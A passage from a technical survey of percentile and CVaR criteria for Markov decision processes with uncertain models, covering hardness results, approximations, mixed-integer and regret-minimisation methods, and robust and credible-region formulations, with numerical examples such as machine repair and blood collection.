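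- For each variable, one vector pays n for yes and another pays n for no. If the policy answers yes with probability p, these two returns are p and 1 − p.

A policy succeeds in a model if its return there is at least 1. For each variable, a policy can succeed in at most one of the two models, and only if it always gives the same answer, so no policy can succeed in more than n + m models. A policy that succeeds in exactly n + m answers every variable deterministically and satisfies every clause, so it solves the 3-SAT instance. An efficient method for deciding whether some policy returns at least 1 with probability (n + m)/(2n + m) would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. The risk level here is n/(2n + m), but adding models in which every policy succeeds, or in which every policy fails, brings it to 0.05 or any other fixed fraction.

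The returns in this construction are all linear in the policy, so the difficulty comes entirely from the quantile. The planner may ignore a certain number of models and must choose which ones. CVaR requires no such choice, and with the same list of models it gives a linear program.

### One policy for several transition models

Uncertain transitions make the problem non-convex for a second reason, which has nothing to do with the quantile. Suppose there are two candidate models, with posterior probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and two decisions in succession, each a choice between left and right. In the first model, the system reaches a reward of 1 only if the planner goes left both times. In the second, it does so only if the planner goes right both times. If the policy goes left with probabilities p and q, its average return without discounting is

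0.55pq + 0.45(1 − p)(1 − q)

Going left twice gives a return of 0.55, the best possible. Going right twice gives 0.45, and every small change to that policy lowers its return. A method that improves the policy in small steps can therefore stop at 0.45, even though the planner is maximising a plain average.

For a single known model, occupancy measures remove this difficulty because they make the return linear. Two models need two occupancy measures, d₁ and d₂, and both must come from the same policy. In every state that both models reach, this requires

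d₁(s, a) · Σ_b d₂(s, b) = d₂(s, a) · Σ_b d₁(s, b)

The equation multiplies one set of unknowns by another, so the feasible set is not convex. Without this equation, the planner would solve each model separately, as if the true model would be revealed before the first decision.

A variant of the 3-SAT construction shows that this coupling alone makes the problem NP-hard. Each clause now becomes a transition model. The system visits the clause's three variables in turn, moves to a reward of 1 as soon as the policy picks a value that satisfies the clause, and ends with a reward of 0 if none of the three values does. Without discounting, a policy can earn a return of 1 in every model only if some assignment satisfies every clause. No return can exceed 1, so the average return is 1 only if the return in every model is 1. The same is true of CVaR at every risk level. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition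 methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, also classify maximising a weighted average over several models as NP-hard.

Replacing VaR with CVaR therefore removes the first source of non-convexity but not the second:

| Objective | Only rewards uncertain | Transitions uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Linear program | NP-hard |
| CVaR, finite list of models | Linear program | NP-hard |
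| VaR, normal posterior | Cone program for δ ≤ 1/2 | Does not apply |
| VaR, general posterior | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The entries in the last column concern policies that depend only on the current state. A policy with memory can also use the states already visited to infer something about the model. In the clause example, it may be able to identify the clause from the variables it has seen. Memory makes better policies possible but greatly enlarges the set to search. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a 2012 result by Chen and Bowling for a family of criteria that includes CVaR but not VaR. If only the rewards are uncertain, an approximate solution can be computed in time polynomial in the number of steps. If the transitions are uncertain too, the time is polynomial in the other quantities only when the number of steps is fixed, and the time bound for Chen and Bowling's method grows exponentially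 with that number.

### A second-order approximation

For Dirichlet posteriors over transitions, Delage and Mannor used an approximation that Mannor and colleagues had developed to study estimation errors. Fix a policy and let T̂ be the posterior mean of its transition matrix. The true matrix is T = T̂ + Δ, where the error Δ has mean zero under the posterior. With X̂ = (I − γT̂)⁻¹, the matrix inverse in the return expands into a series:

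(I − γT)⁻¹ = X̂ + γX̂ΔX̂ + γ²X̂ΔX̂ΔX̂ + …

Taking the posterior mean removes the second term, because Δ averages to zero. The third term contains products of errors, whose averages are posterior variances and covariances. If the planner knows the rewards and drops all later terms, the mean return is approximately

E[v] ≈ v̂ + γ²X̂Q̂v̂

where v̂ = X̂r is the return under the mean model and Q̂ is the posterior mean of ΔX̂Δ. Errors in different states are independent under the usual prior, so Q̂ requires only the covariances among transitions out of the same state. For a Dirichlet distribution these follow directly from the counts.

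The introductory example gives a quick check of the approximation. Its process pays 1 at each step and continues with a fixed but unknown probability, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 1/2. The mean model continues with probability 1/2 and returns 1.333. The probability's variance is 1/12, so the correction is 0.25 × (4/3)³ / 12, or 0.049. This brings the approximation to 1.383, compared with an exact mean of 1.386.

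The series is less reliable when the errors are large or the discount factor is close to 1. Mannor and colleagues justify dropping the later terms when the size of Δ is below (1 − γ)/γ, since the terms then shrink geometrically. This limit is 1 for γ = 0.5 but only about 0.02 for γ = 0.98, the discount factor in the catalogue study.

Delage and Mannor's objective F averages the approximation over the starting states:

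F(π) = qᵀ(v̂ + γ²X̂Q̂v̂)

They proved that the policy with the highest F is within O(1/√(δN*)) of the best possible value of the percentile criterion, for δ ≤ 1/2. N* is the number of observed transitions for the least-tried state-action pair. The minimum is taken over all pairs, including actions that a good policy would never take, so there is no guarantee if even one pair is untried.

F approximates the mean return and does not contain the risk level δ, so maximising it gives the same policy at δ = 0.01 as at δ = 0.50. The guarantee holds because the quantile moves towards the mean as data accumulate. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the δ-quantile is at most √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations below the mean, and the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N*. Multiplying these two factors gives the rate in the theorem.

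The guarantee is therefore weakest when data are scarce, which is when a cautious planner needs it most. For the new action with three successes in three trials, the second-order correction is zero because the return is linear in the success rate. F therefore scores the new action at its posterior mean of 0.80, above the old action's 0.60. A planner who maximises F chooses the new action, while one who maximises the 5% quantile keeps the old one. With N* = 3 and δ = 0.05, 1/√(δN*) is 2.6, although success rates range only from 0 to 1. It falls to 0.1 only at N* = 2,000, and the theorem multiplies it by a constant that depends on the problem.

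In the catalogue data, the omitted spread seems to matter more than the bias correction. Mannor and colleagues found an average bias of 0.42% of the policy's value and a standard deviation of 3.33%, using parts of the data with about 1.6 million observations each and γ = 0.98. If the errors are normal, the 5% quantile is about 5.5% below the mean, which is 13 times the bias. The earlier conference paper had already concluded that correcting an estimate's bias helps little when the noise is so much larger. The correction could still change which policy looks best if some policies rely more than others on poorly known transitions.

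Mannor and colleagues also derived a second-order formula for the variance of the return. They found that errors in the catalogue estimates were consistent with a normal distribution. A planner could therefore subtract 1.645 approximate standard deviations from F to get a score that does depend on the risk level, though it would be no easier to maximise.

F is non-convex in the policy. Occupancy measures make the return under the mean model linear, but the correction depends on the policy through three copies of the matrix inverse X̂ and through the covariances in Q̂, which contain squared action probabilities. No standard change of variables makes all of these linear at once. However, evaluating F for a given policy is fast, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that global optimisation methods find useful policies in practice. Mannor said solvers at the time could handle at most about 1,000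 states.

### When to repair a machine

Mannor's slides include a test of the cone program on a machine that wears out over 50 states. The planner knows how the machine ages but not the average costs, which have normal distributions. In the earlier states, running the machine costs about 0 and repairing it costs 130 (variance 1). In the last state, the planner can repair the machine at a cost of 130 (variance 20) or leave it unrepaired at a cost of 100 (variance 800).

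A planner who ignores uncertainty prefers the cost of 100. The cone program also accounts for the variances, and a calculation for a single visit to the last state shows how much they matter. Because these are costs, the planner wants a low 95% quantile.

| Choice in the last state | Mean cost | 95% quantile of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 100.0 | 146.5 |
| Always repair | 130.0 | 137.4 |
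| Repair 85% of the time | 125.5 | 134.9 |

If the two costs are independent, the best choice is again a mixture. The mixture has a lower average cost and a lower 95% quantile than regular repair. The planner can avoid the last state by repairing earlier, when the cost is almost certain. The 95% quantile of an earlier repair is only 131.6, but the planner pays sooner and must repair more often.

Mannor compares the discounted costs of a policy that ignores the uncertainty, one that guards against the worst case, and one that satisfies the chance constraint. The comparison favors the chance-constrained policy because the cone program that produces it is exact for normal costs. Whenever the simulated costs come from the same distributions, that policy has the best possible quantile at the chosen risk level. The simulation can measure the benefit, but not how well the policy would do if real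 repair costs were skewed or the posterior were wrong.

Delage and Mannor also studied machine repair with uncertain probabilities of deterioration. This version became a standard test for later exact methods, including the one in Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton's *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (2021).

### Deciding where to collect data

The 2007 conference paper also considers a planner who can use money, time or computation to reduce the uncertainty before committing to a policy. Delage and Mannor propose an exploration strategy that weighs the benefit of reducing uncertainty against the resources required. The strategy is based on the value of information, which Dearden, Friedman and Andre define in *Model based Bayesian Exploration* as the expected improvement in future decisions from information gained by exploring. Under the percentile criterion, a planner can measure this improvement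 as the average increase in the guaranteed return.

Suppose the planner in the two-action example can learn the true mean reward of either A or B exactly. If the planner measures A, the best guaranteed return is the larger of the revealed value and 0.736. This return averages 1.094 over the posterior, compared with 0.744 without the measurement. If the planner measures B, the guaranteed return is almost always the revealed value, and it averages 0.900. The table compares these gains with the gains in expected return for a planner who maximises the posterior mean.

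| Gain per step | From measuring A | From measuring B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner maximises the mean | 0.153 | 0.008 |
| Planner maximises the 5% quantile | 0.351 | 0.156 |

Both planners should measure A first if the costs are equal. Measuring B is worth very little to the planner who maximises the mean, because that planner already intends to play A and would switch only if B turned out to be better than 1.0. It is worth much more to the quantile planner, because it removes the uncertainty about the action that planner relies on most.

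Measuring A raises the quantile planner's expected reward from 0.906 to 1.144, because the planner learns whether the riskier action is worth playing. Measuring B lowers it slightly, to 0.900, because the planner stops using A as a hedge. Measuring B raises only the reward the planner can promise, by 0.156. That may be worth paying for if a lender or regulator requires a guarantee, but a planner who wants to earn more should spend the money on measuring A.

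## Optimising over a finite set of sampled models, 2012–2021

Delage and Mannor's efficient methods need either normally distributed rewards or plenty of data on every transition. A planner who has neither can draw M models from the posterior, treat them as the only possible ones, and look for the policy with the best δ-quantile across them. Rewards and transitions can both be uncertain and can depend on each other in any way. The problem is still NP-hard, but commercial optimisation software accepts it in this form.

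### One yes-or-no variable per model

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program. They minimise a quantile of costs. For returns, the program maximises the promised level y subject to four conditions:

- Σ_s q(s) v_m(s) ≥ y − B z_m for every model m
- Σ_m f_m z_m ≤ δ, with each z_m either 0 or 1
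- v_m(s) ≤ r_m(s, a) + γ Σ_(s′) p_m(s′ | s, a) v_m(s′) + B(1 − w(s, a)) for every m, s and a
- Σ_a w(s, a) = 1 for every s, with each w(s, a) either 0 or 1

Here f_m is the probability of model m, v_m(s) is the return from state s in that model, and B is a large constant. Setting z_m = 1 allows the return in model m to fall below y. The models with z_m = 1 can have a total probability of at most δ. The variable w(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s. For that action, the third condition limits v_m(s) to the policy's true return, while B switches the condition off for all other actions. The same w appears in every model, so the planner cannot use a different policy for each.

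With 100 equally likely models and δ = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to choose five models to exempt from the constraint, and the solver must search over policies at the same time. It uses branch and bound, first letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which gives an easy problem and an upper bound on y. It then fixes the variables one by one and drops every branch whose bound is below the y of the best policy found so far. Making B larger than necessary weakens these bounds.

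Meraklı and Küçükyavuz therefore begin by solving each model separately for its best and worst possible return. The δ-quantile of the best returns is an upper bound on y, and the δ-quantile of the worst returns is a lower bound. The planner has to excuse any model whose best return is below the lower bound. The same calculations also give smaller values of B. Together with a good starting policy, these steps raised the number of test problems solved within an hour from 60 to 146 out of 225.

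The program above covers only deterministic policies. With randomised policies, it would contain products of the unknowns w(s, a) and v_m(s′), which would make it non-convex. In the tests, the randomised policies found by a solver for local optima improved the quantile by at most 0.65%. An upper bound on the possible gain averages 3.5% but reaches 20% for one problem size, so randomisation may improve the quantile by more than the solver found.

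### Collecting blood for a slow disaster

The test problems concern a blood centre that supports relief operations during a slow-onset disaster, such as a famine or a war. Each week, the centre decides how many vehicles to send to distant areas, and each vehicle brings back 20 packs of blood. The weekly demand rate could be anything from 30 to 130 packs, the supply rate from 20 to 80, and the remaining shelf life from one to six weeks. Each sampled model has one fixed value for each of these three quantities. The state is the stock in batches of ten. The problems have 6, 11 or 16 states and three to five actions.

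The table shows average solution times at δ = 0.05 over five random problems of each size, with a one-hour limit. The gap is the remaining distance between the value of the best policy found and the solver's bound.

| States, actions | Deterministic policies | 50 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | 729 | 0.5 seconds | 74 seconds |
| 6, 5 | 15,625 | 7 seconds | All timed out, gap 8.4% |
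| 16, 3 | 43 million | 48 seconds | 33 minutes, two timed out |
| 16, 5 | 150 billion | 48 minutes, four timed out, gap 2.7% | All timed out, gap 6.3% |

For the smallest problems, enumeration is a better method than a mixed-integer program. Evaluating all 15,625 policies in 1,000 models means solving about 16 million systems of six equations, which takes a few minutes at most and gives the exact answer. Enumeration is infeasible with 16 states and five actions, but the mixed-integer program also fails at that size.

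Restricting the policies helped much more than improving the formulation. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz noticed that the best policies were monotone, meaning they never send more vehicles when the stock is higher. When they required monotonicity, the average solution time was 636 seconds at δ = 0.05, and for almost all problems the result was at least as good as the best policy from the unrestricted search. Even with 16 states and five actions, there are only 4,845 monotone policies, few enough to check one at a time. However, nobody has proved that the best quantile policy must be monotone.

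A heuristic they proposed was less successful. It discards the models whose best achievable returns are lowest, then plans against the worst of the remaining models, which may differ at every step. At δ = 0.05, the resulting cost quantile was on average 3.9% worse than the best one found, and the heuristic could take more than an hour on large problems. Averaging the parameters and solving a single MDP was 3.8% worse and took at most 15 seconds.

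Policies based on the averaged parameters did much worse in some cases. With 50 models, 6 states and 5 actions, optimising the 95% cost quantile made it 22.9% lower than under such a policy. Policies that minimise the average cost over the whole list of models came closer. With 50 or 100 models, their quantile was at most 5.3% above the best one found, and with 250 or 500 it was at most 3.1% above. In some of the larger problems, the average-cost policy had the better quantile because the search for the quantile policy ran out of time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning for a list of models instead of a single averaged one, and less from replacing the average with a quantile.

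These gains are all measured on the models the optimiser used. With 50 models and δ = 0.05, the planner can ignore two, so the claimed level depends on the third-worst model in a single sample. A planner should therefore check the policy on a fresh sample, as with any scenario method.

### Weighted averages and fixed targets

Lists of models also arise without sampling, when published studies disagree. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, treat each source as one model and maximise the weighted average of the returns. They apply this to blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, where published models of cardiovascular risk conflict. This objective has no quantile and needs no variables for excused models, but optimising it is also NP-hard. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz attribute the main difficulty to the number of possible policies, whatever the risk measure.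 But the quantile adds to this difficulty. Finding the best monotone policy took 47 seconds on average when the planner could excuse no models and 636 seconds at δ = 0.05.

In their work on decomposition methods, Steimle et al. avoid the constant B by searching over policies directly. The search first computes an optimal policy for each model separately, which is easy and gives an upper bound. It then requires these policies to take the same action in one state at one time step, creates a branch for each possible action, and re-optimises the rest of each policy separately. It drops a branch when the weighted average of these optimistic returns is below that of the best common policy found so far. For the percentile criterion, the δ-quantile of the optimistic returns can serve as the bound.

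The method solved 409 of 480 machine-maintenance problems to within 1% of the optimum in five minutes each, while mixed-integer programming solved 50. The problems were tiny, with 4 or 8 states, actions and time steps, and 5 to 20 models. The worst-case running time grows linearly with the number of models but exponentially with the number of states times the number of steps. Ahluwalia and colleagues use a similar search for problems with an infinite horizon.

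Solution time depends on how much the models disagree as well as on how many there are. Steimle et al. drew transition probabilities from Dirichlet distributions whose parameters summed to between 0.1 and 100. A sum of 100 corresponds to about 100 observations of each state-action pair. At 100, the search took about 0.1 seconds or less, because the policy for the averaged parameters was already nearly optimal. At 1, problems with 4 states, 4 actions, 8 steps and 20 models took 281 seconds on average, with an average remaining gap of 10.9%. Exact methods are thus slowest when data are scarce, which is also when the choice of objective matters most.

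When exact search takes too long, a planner can accept a local optimum. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives a method that repeatedly adjusts the model weights and improves the policy without ever lowering the average return.

Another way to break up the problem is to fix the target in advance. In *Solving Uncertain MDPs with Objectives that Are Separable over Instantiations*, Adulyasak, Varakantham and colleagues (2015) maximise the share of sampled models in which a policy earns at least a given percentage of that model's best possible return. Charnes and Cooper's P-model also maximises the probability of reaching a fixed target, but in the 2015 paper the target differs from model to model, so a policy that earns little can still count as a success in a model where no policy can earn much.

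With the targets fixed, only the shared policy connects the models. Adulyasak and colleagues gave each model its own policy and penalised differences between these policies. This splits the problem into small subproblems, and the method adjusts the penalties after each round. They tested it on rescue robots in grids of 15 to 35 cells, with 10 time steps and up to 25 sampled maps. For the simpler objective of maximising the average return, the policies were within 12% of the optimum, and the running time grew linearly with the number of maps, while that of a mixed-integer program grew exponentially. For the fixed-target objective, they had no exact solutions to compare with. Their policies met the target in more maps than a policy for the averaged map did, but the advantage shrank as the number of maps grew.

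### Facing one of the k worst models

In 2012, Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, asked which objectives a planner can optimise efficiently for any posterior that a computer can sample from. They score a policy by a weighted average of all its quantiles, with more weight on some percentiles than on others. They call such a set of weights a percentile measure. If the weights have a density g, the score is

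∫₀¹ g(u) VaR_u(R) du

A constant density gives the mean return. A density of 1/δ up to δ and zero above it gives CVaR. VaR puts all the weight on percentile δ, and the worst case puts it all on percentile 0.

The k-of-N measures are a family of these weights with a simple meaning. Draw N models from the posterior, rank them by the policy's return, and pick one of the k worst at random. The score is the policy's expected return in the chosen model. A model at percentile u is among the k worst if fewer than k of the other N − 1 models are worse, so the density is

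g(u) = (N/k) Σ C(N−1, j) u^j (1 − u)^(N−1−j), summed over j = 0, …, k − 1

This density falls as u rises. If N grows while k/N stays fixed, it approaches the step that defines CVaR at δ = k/N.

For the new action with three successes in three trials, the 1-of-N score is the expected lowest of N success rates drawn from the posterior. It is 0.800 for N = 1, 0.618 for N = 4 and 0.588 for N = 5. The old action has a success rate of 0.60, so a planner switches to the new one under 1-of-4 but not under 1-of-5. The 10-of-50 measure has the same ratio k/N as 1-of-5, but its score is only 0.542, close to the CVaR of 0.535 at δ = 0.20, because its density drops more sharply.

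Chen and Bowling treat the problem as a game. Chance draws N models, an opponent selects the k that are worst for the planner's policy, and chance picks one of them. The planner then acts in that model without knowing which it is. The planner's best strategy in this game is the policy with the highest k-of-N score. To find it, they use regret minimisation, a method developed for games such as poker. Each round has four steps:

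1. Draw N new models and evaluate the current policy in each.
2. Pick one of the k worst models at random.
3. At every decision point, add to each action's running total how much more it would have earned in that model than the current policy. This total is the action's regret.
4. In the next round, choose each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions whose regret is negative.

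An opponent who always selects the k worst models has no regret. If the planner's average regret also tends to zero, play approaches an equilibrium. The error bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds and does not depend on the number of possible lists of sampled models.

### Which weights are tractable

The method extends to any density that never increases with the percentile, provided that it has a limited number of pieces and does not change too steeply within any of them. The proof approximates the density by a step function that also never increases. Such a function is a sum of single steps with positive weights. Each single step corresponds to a CVaR, which a k-of-N measure can approximate. The game can therefore begin with a random draw that determines which k-of-N measure applies.

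CVaR meets the condition because its density is a single downward step. The worst case has no density, but it is the limit of 1-of-N as N grows, and no percentile has less weight than a higher one. A single percentile fails because δ has positive weight and the worse percentiles below it have none. A narrow band around the 5% quantile shows what goes wrong. The average of the quantiles between 4% and 6% is

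3 · CVaR_0.06 − 2 · CVaR_0.04

The negative term rewards a policy for doing badly in the worst 4% of models, and no opponent in the game can do this. The difference of two concave functions is also generally not concave. Chen and Bowling proved only that their condition is sufficient, and conjectured that some form of it is also necessary.

The result is consistent with the NP-hardness of optimising CVaR under uncertain transitions, because that hardness concerns policies that depend only on the current state. Chen and Bowling allow policies that depend on every earlier state and action. The planner can then assign a separate variable to the probability of choosing each complete sequence of actions, and the return in every model is linear in these variables. A planner without memory must use the same action probabilities after different histories, so the return contains products of those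 probabilities.

The cost of memory is the number of histories, which is why the time bound for their method grows exponentially with the horizon. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number of decision points is

S((SA)^H − 1) / (SA − 1)

With 9 states and 3 actions, there are 6,813 decision points for three steps and about 70 trillion for ten. If only the rewards are uncertain and the planner does not observe them while acting, past states provide no useful information, so S · H decision points are enough, or 27 for three steps and 90 for ten.

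Chen and Bowling mention sequential medical trials with two or three stages as a practical example of short horizons. They test their method on a simulated diabetes patient who chooses an insulin dose at each of three daily meals. The patient's sensitivity to insulin is unknown and affects all transitions together. On more than 10,000 new models, the policy that maximises the average return did better at almost every percentile than the best policy for the averaged model. The 10-of-50 policy did worse than the 1-of-5 policy in favourable models, with a small gain in the worst 20%. The simulation is deliberately simplified, and the insulin dose even influences the size of the next meal, so the test shows that the method works as intended but offers no medical guidance.

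*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) later used the same measures to choose a small set of test cases that limits the error for the hardest combinations of policy and test conditions.

### Mixing the mean with CVaR

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the percentile criterion for ignoring both the mean and everything below the quantile. They maximise

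(1 − λ) · mean return + λ · CVaR_δ

over the posterior, where λ is between 0 and 1. The density of this objective is 1 − λ + λ/δ up to δ and 1 − λ above it, so it meets Chen and Bowling's condition. For policies that look only at the current state, it is still NP-hard.

Lobo and colleagues also prove that a planner who maximises the posterior mean return, with a correct prior, earns the predicted return on average. This removes the optimistic bias that Mannor and colleagues found when planners optimise on point estimates. In a small test, returns fell far short of predictions when planning used the observed transition frequencies, and less so when it used the averaged model. However, the theorem assumes an exact posterior, and planning with a finite set of sampled models can bring back some of the bias.

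Their exact method is another mixed-integer program for deterministic policies. CVaR needs no binary variable for each model, so the only binary variables are those for the policy. For larger problems, they replace the average return over several models with the return in a single averaged model, and let the weights of the models differ from state to state. The error bound for this approximation is weak. With γ = 0.9, a policy's discounted visit counts add up to 10 over all states, so its counts in two models can differ by up to 20 in total. The bound is informative only if the total difference is less than about 1.1.

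The first experiment is a pest-control problem with 51 population levels, 5 pesticide choices and 100 sampled models, with δ = 0.30 and λ = 0.5. The policy for the averaged model has the highest mean profit but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. The policy optimised for the percentile criterion is safer, but has a lower mean profit and still has a fat tail of losses. The soft-robust policies offer better combinations of mean and CVaR. However, the percentile policy comes from a cautious approximation based on credible regions, so the comparison does not show how an exact quantile policy would have performed.

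In the second experiment, the planner decides each month whether to give a simulated cancer patient chemotherapy. With a suitable λ, the approximate method beats two deep-learning methods on both the mean and CVaR. On the 100 models used for planning, a higher λ raises CVaR and lowers the mean, as intended, but this pattern does not fully hold on 50 new models. At δ = 0.10, CVaR on the new models is the average of only five returns, so chance may explain some of the discrepancy.

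### Giving up the exact quantile

A planner who replaces VaR with CVaR still has a valid guarantee, since VaR is never below CVaR at the same level. The soft-robust score provides no such guarantee. At δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.25, the new action with three successes scores 0.695, far above its 5% quantile of 0.473. The planner also has to choose λ, which is harder to explain to a regulator than a probability of falling short. At δ = 0.05, the planner switches to the new action if λ is below about 0.47, and the problem provides no basis for choosing between 0.4 and 0.5.

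In return, the planner gets an objective that depends on the size of the worst losses. Even with uncertain transitions, the planner can minimise regret if the horizon is short and the policy can use memory. Otherwise, searching over policies remains hard under either objective.

The planner can calculate a policy's quantile on new models, whatever objective produced the policy, and can also estimate how much better another policy might be. If each model is solved separately for its best return, the δ-quantile of those returns is an upper bound on the δ-quantile return of any single policy on the same models. For the blood centre at δ = 0.05, the corresponding lower bound on cost was on average 4.8% below the best policy's cost quantile, and 20% below it for the problem size with the largest gap.

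## From credible regions to quantile Bellman updates, 2010–2023

Mixed-integer programs for the percentile criterion are slow partly because the solver must choose which models to ignore while searching for a policy. A planner can separate the two decisions by first fixing a set U of models that contains the true one with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, then searching for the policy with the best return under the worst model in U. The second step is called a robust MDP, and U is its ambiguity set. For suitable choices of U, solving a robust MDP takes little more computation than solving an ordinary one.

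The worst-case return bounds the quantile from below. For any policy π, let

y = min over M in U of R(π, M)

The true model M is in U with probability at least 1 − δ, and if it is, the policy π returns at least y. Therefore VaR_δ(R(π, M)) ≥ y. The argument works for a set U of any shape, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* points out.

How close y comes to the quantile depends on which models the set leaves out. For the new action with three successes in three trials, the interval from 0.473 to 1 contains 95% of the posterior, and its worst member is exactly the 5% quantile. The central interval from 0.398 to 0.994 and the interval from 0 to 0.987 also contain 95%, but the first guarantees only 0.398 and the second guarantees nothing. It is obvious which end to cut off when there is one action, but with many states the harmful direction depends on the policy, which the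 planner does not know yet.

### Rectangular sets

In an ordinary MDP, dynamic programming repeatedly recomputes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. One such recomputation is a Bellman update. The robust version adds a search for the worst transition probabilities:

v(s) ← max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of { r(s, a) + γ Σ_(s′) p(s′) v(s′) }

where U(s, a) is the set of candidate transition probabilities for action a in state s. In 2003 Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, proposed an early algorithm for finding policies that are robust to errors in these probabilities.

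The update finds the worst case separately for each state and action, so it is correct only if all these worst cases can occur in the same model. They can in an (s, a)-rectangular set, because it contains every combination of one member from each U(s, a). Lowering the value of one state never raises the value of another, so the separate worst cases together form the worst model overall.

This structure can make the guaranteed return too low. Suppose a policy visits two states in turn, and exactly one of them gives a reward of 1, but the planner does not know which. The return is 1 either way. The smallest rectangular set that contains both models also contains one in which neither state gives a reward, so the guaranteed return is 0. The same thing happens whenever one unknown factor affects many transitions, as insulin sensitivity does in Chen and Bowling's diabetes simulation.

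An s-rectangular set is more flexible than an (s, a)-rectangular one because it can link the actions within a state, though not across states. If exactly one of two actions in a state gives a reward of 1, an s-rectangular set can represent this, and choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss guarantees an average reward of 0.5. An (s, a)-rectangular set would also include the case where neither action gives a reward, so no policy could guarantee more than 0.

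Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without any such structure, even computing the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) found in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that only s-rectangular sets remain tractable whatever the rewards are. Other structures can be tractable in a weaker sense.

### Credible regions and the δ/(SA) split

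A credible region is a set that contains the true parameters with a stated posterior probability. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) describe how to build one for a robust MDP by taking, for each state and action, all transition probabilities within an L1 distance ψ of the posterior mean. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, so moving a probability of 0.1 from one next state to another gives a distance of 0.2.

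To find ψ, the planner draws many models from the posterior, sorts them by distance from the mean, and picks the smallest radius that contains the required share. The planner can also easily find the worst model in the set by moving ψ/2 of the probability from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) developed fast algorithms for robust updates with L1 sets.

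The guarantee requires all S · A regions together to contain the truth. By Boole's inequality, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if each region excludes the truth with probability at most δ/(SA). With 50 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.0002.

Such a small tail is hard to estimate. With 1,000 posterior draws, the rule picks the largest distance in the sample. A new draw would exceed that distance about 0.1% of the time, five times the permitted rate. If the 250 regions are independent, the probability that they all contain the truth is about 78%, not the nominal 95%. The planner needs many thousands of draws to reach 95%, although the worst-case return is usually so conservative that the shortfall may do no harm.

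### When nobody trusts the prior

A credible region depends on the posterior, so its guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. For the new action, the sceptic's Beta(1, 2) prior lowers the 5% quantile from 0.473 to 0.343. With many states and little data, the prior's effect can be much larger.

A planner can avoid the prior by computing a frequentist confidence region from the data. The rule for computing it produces a region that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever that model is. This probability is over random data, with the model held fixed. Wiesemann and colleagues derive such a region from a single observed history of the MDP, then find the policy with the best worst-case return over the region by solving conic programs of moderate size.

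For three successes in three trials, the frequentist lower bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.368, the cube root of 0.05. If the new action's true success rate were any lower, three successes in a row would have a probability below 5%. The Bayesian bound of 0.473 lacks this guarantee. If the true rate were 0.45, three successes in a row would have a probability of 9.1%, and the bound would then exceed the true rate. The choice of approach can also change the decision. At δ = 0.20, the frequentist bound is 0.585, so the planner keeps the old action with its success rate of 0.60. With the uniform prior, the Bayesian bound is 0.669, so the planner chooses the new action.

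In a large MDP, frequentist regions need a lot of data. Petrik and Russell give a standard radius based on Hoeffding's inequality, for n observations of a state-action pair:

ψ = √((2/n) ln(SA · 2^S / δ))

The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2. With 50 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a radius above 2 for n ≤ 21, so the region excludes no distributions until every state-action pair has 22 observations. Reducing the radius to 0.2 takes about 2,160 observations per pair, or 540,000 in total, mostly because of the term 2^S. If the planner knows in advance how the states rank in value, that term drops out and about 620 observations per pair are enough.

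Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, still used prior knowledge but required less of it. Their planner specifies nested sets and a minimum probability for each, then maximises the expected return under the worst distribution that satisfies these minimums.

Suppose the planner is at least 50% sure that the new action's success rate is above 0.841 and at least 95% sure that it is above 0.473, which are the median and 5% quantile under the uniform prior. The worst distribution consistent with these statements puts 50% of its weight at 0.841, 45% at 0.473 and 5% at 0, for an average of 0.633. The planner can therefore solve an ordinary robust MDP in which the new action's success rate is at least 0.633. The sceptic would reject both statements. Statements based on the sceptic's median and 5% quantile, 0.686 and 0.343, hold under both priors, but they lower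 the worst average to 0.497, so the planner chooses the old action.

The reduction to an ordinary robust MDP works because, when the parameters of different states are independent, the average return depends only on the average parameters. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, call this independence essential. They also extend the method to sets that do not overlap, which suit a posterior with several peaks, and to information about means and variances. In their simulations of machine replacement and path planning, the extended method outperformed both the nested sets and standard robust planning.

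Nested sets address doubt about the prior, but they change the objective. The planner now maximises the average return under a pessimistic distribution, not the return that the policy reaches with 95% probability. The average is 0.633, well above the 5% quantile of 0.473.

### A set that is too wide in the wrong direction

Even with a perfect prior, a credible region can be far too cautious. Lobo and colleagues illustrate this in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* with an example that first appeared in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*. A process moves from an initial state to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the three transition probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), and the risk level is 0.20.

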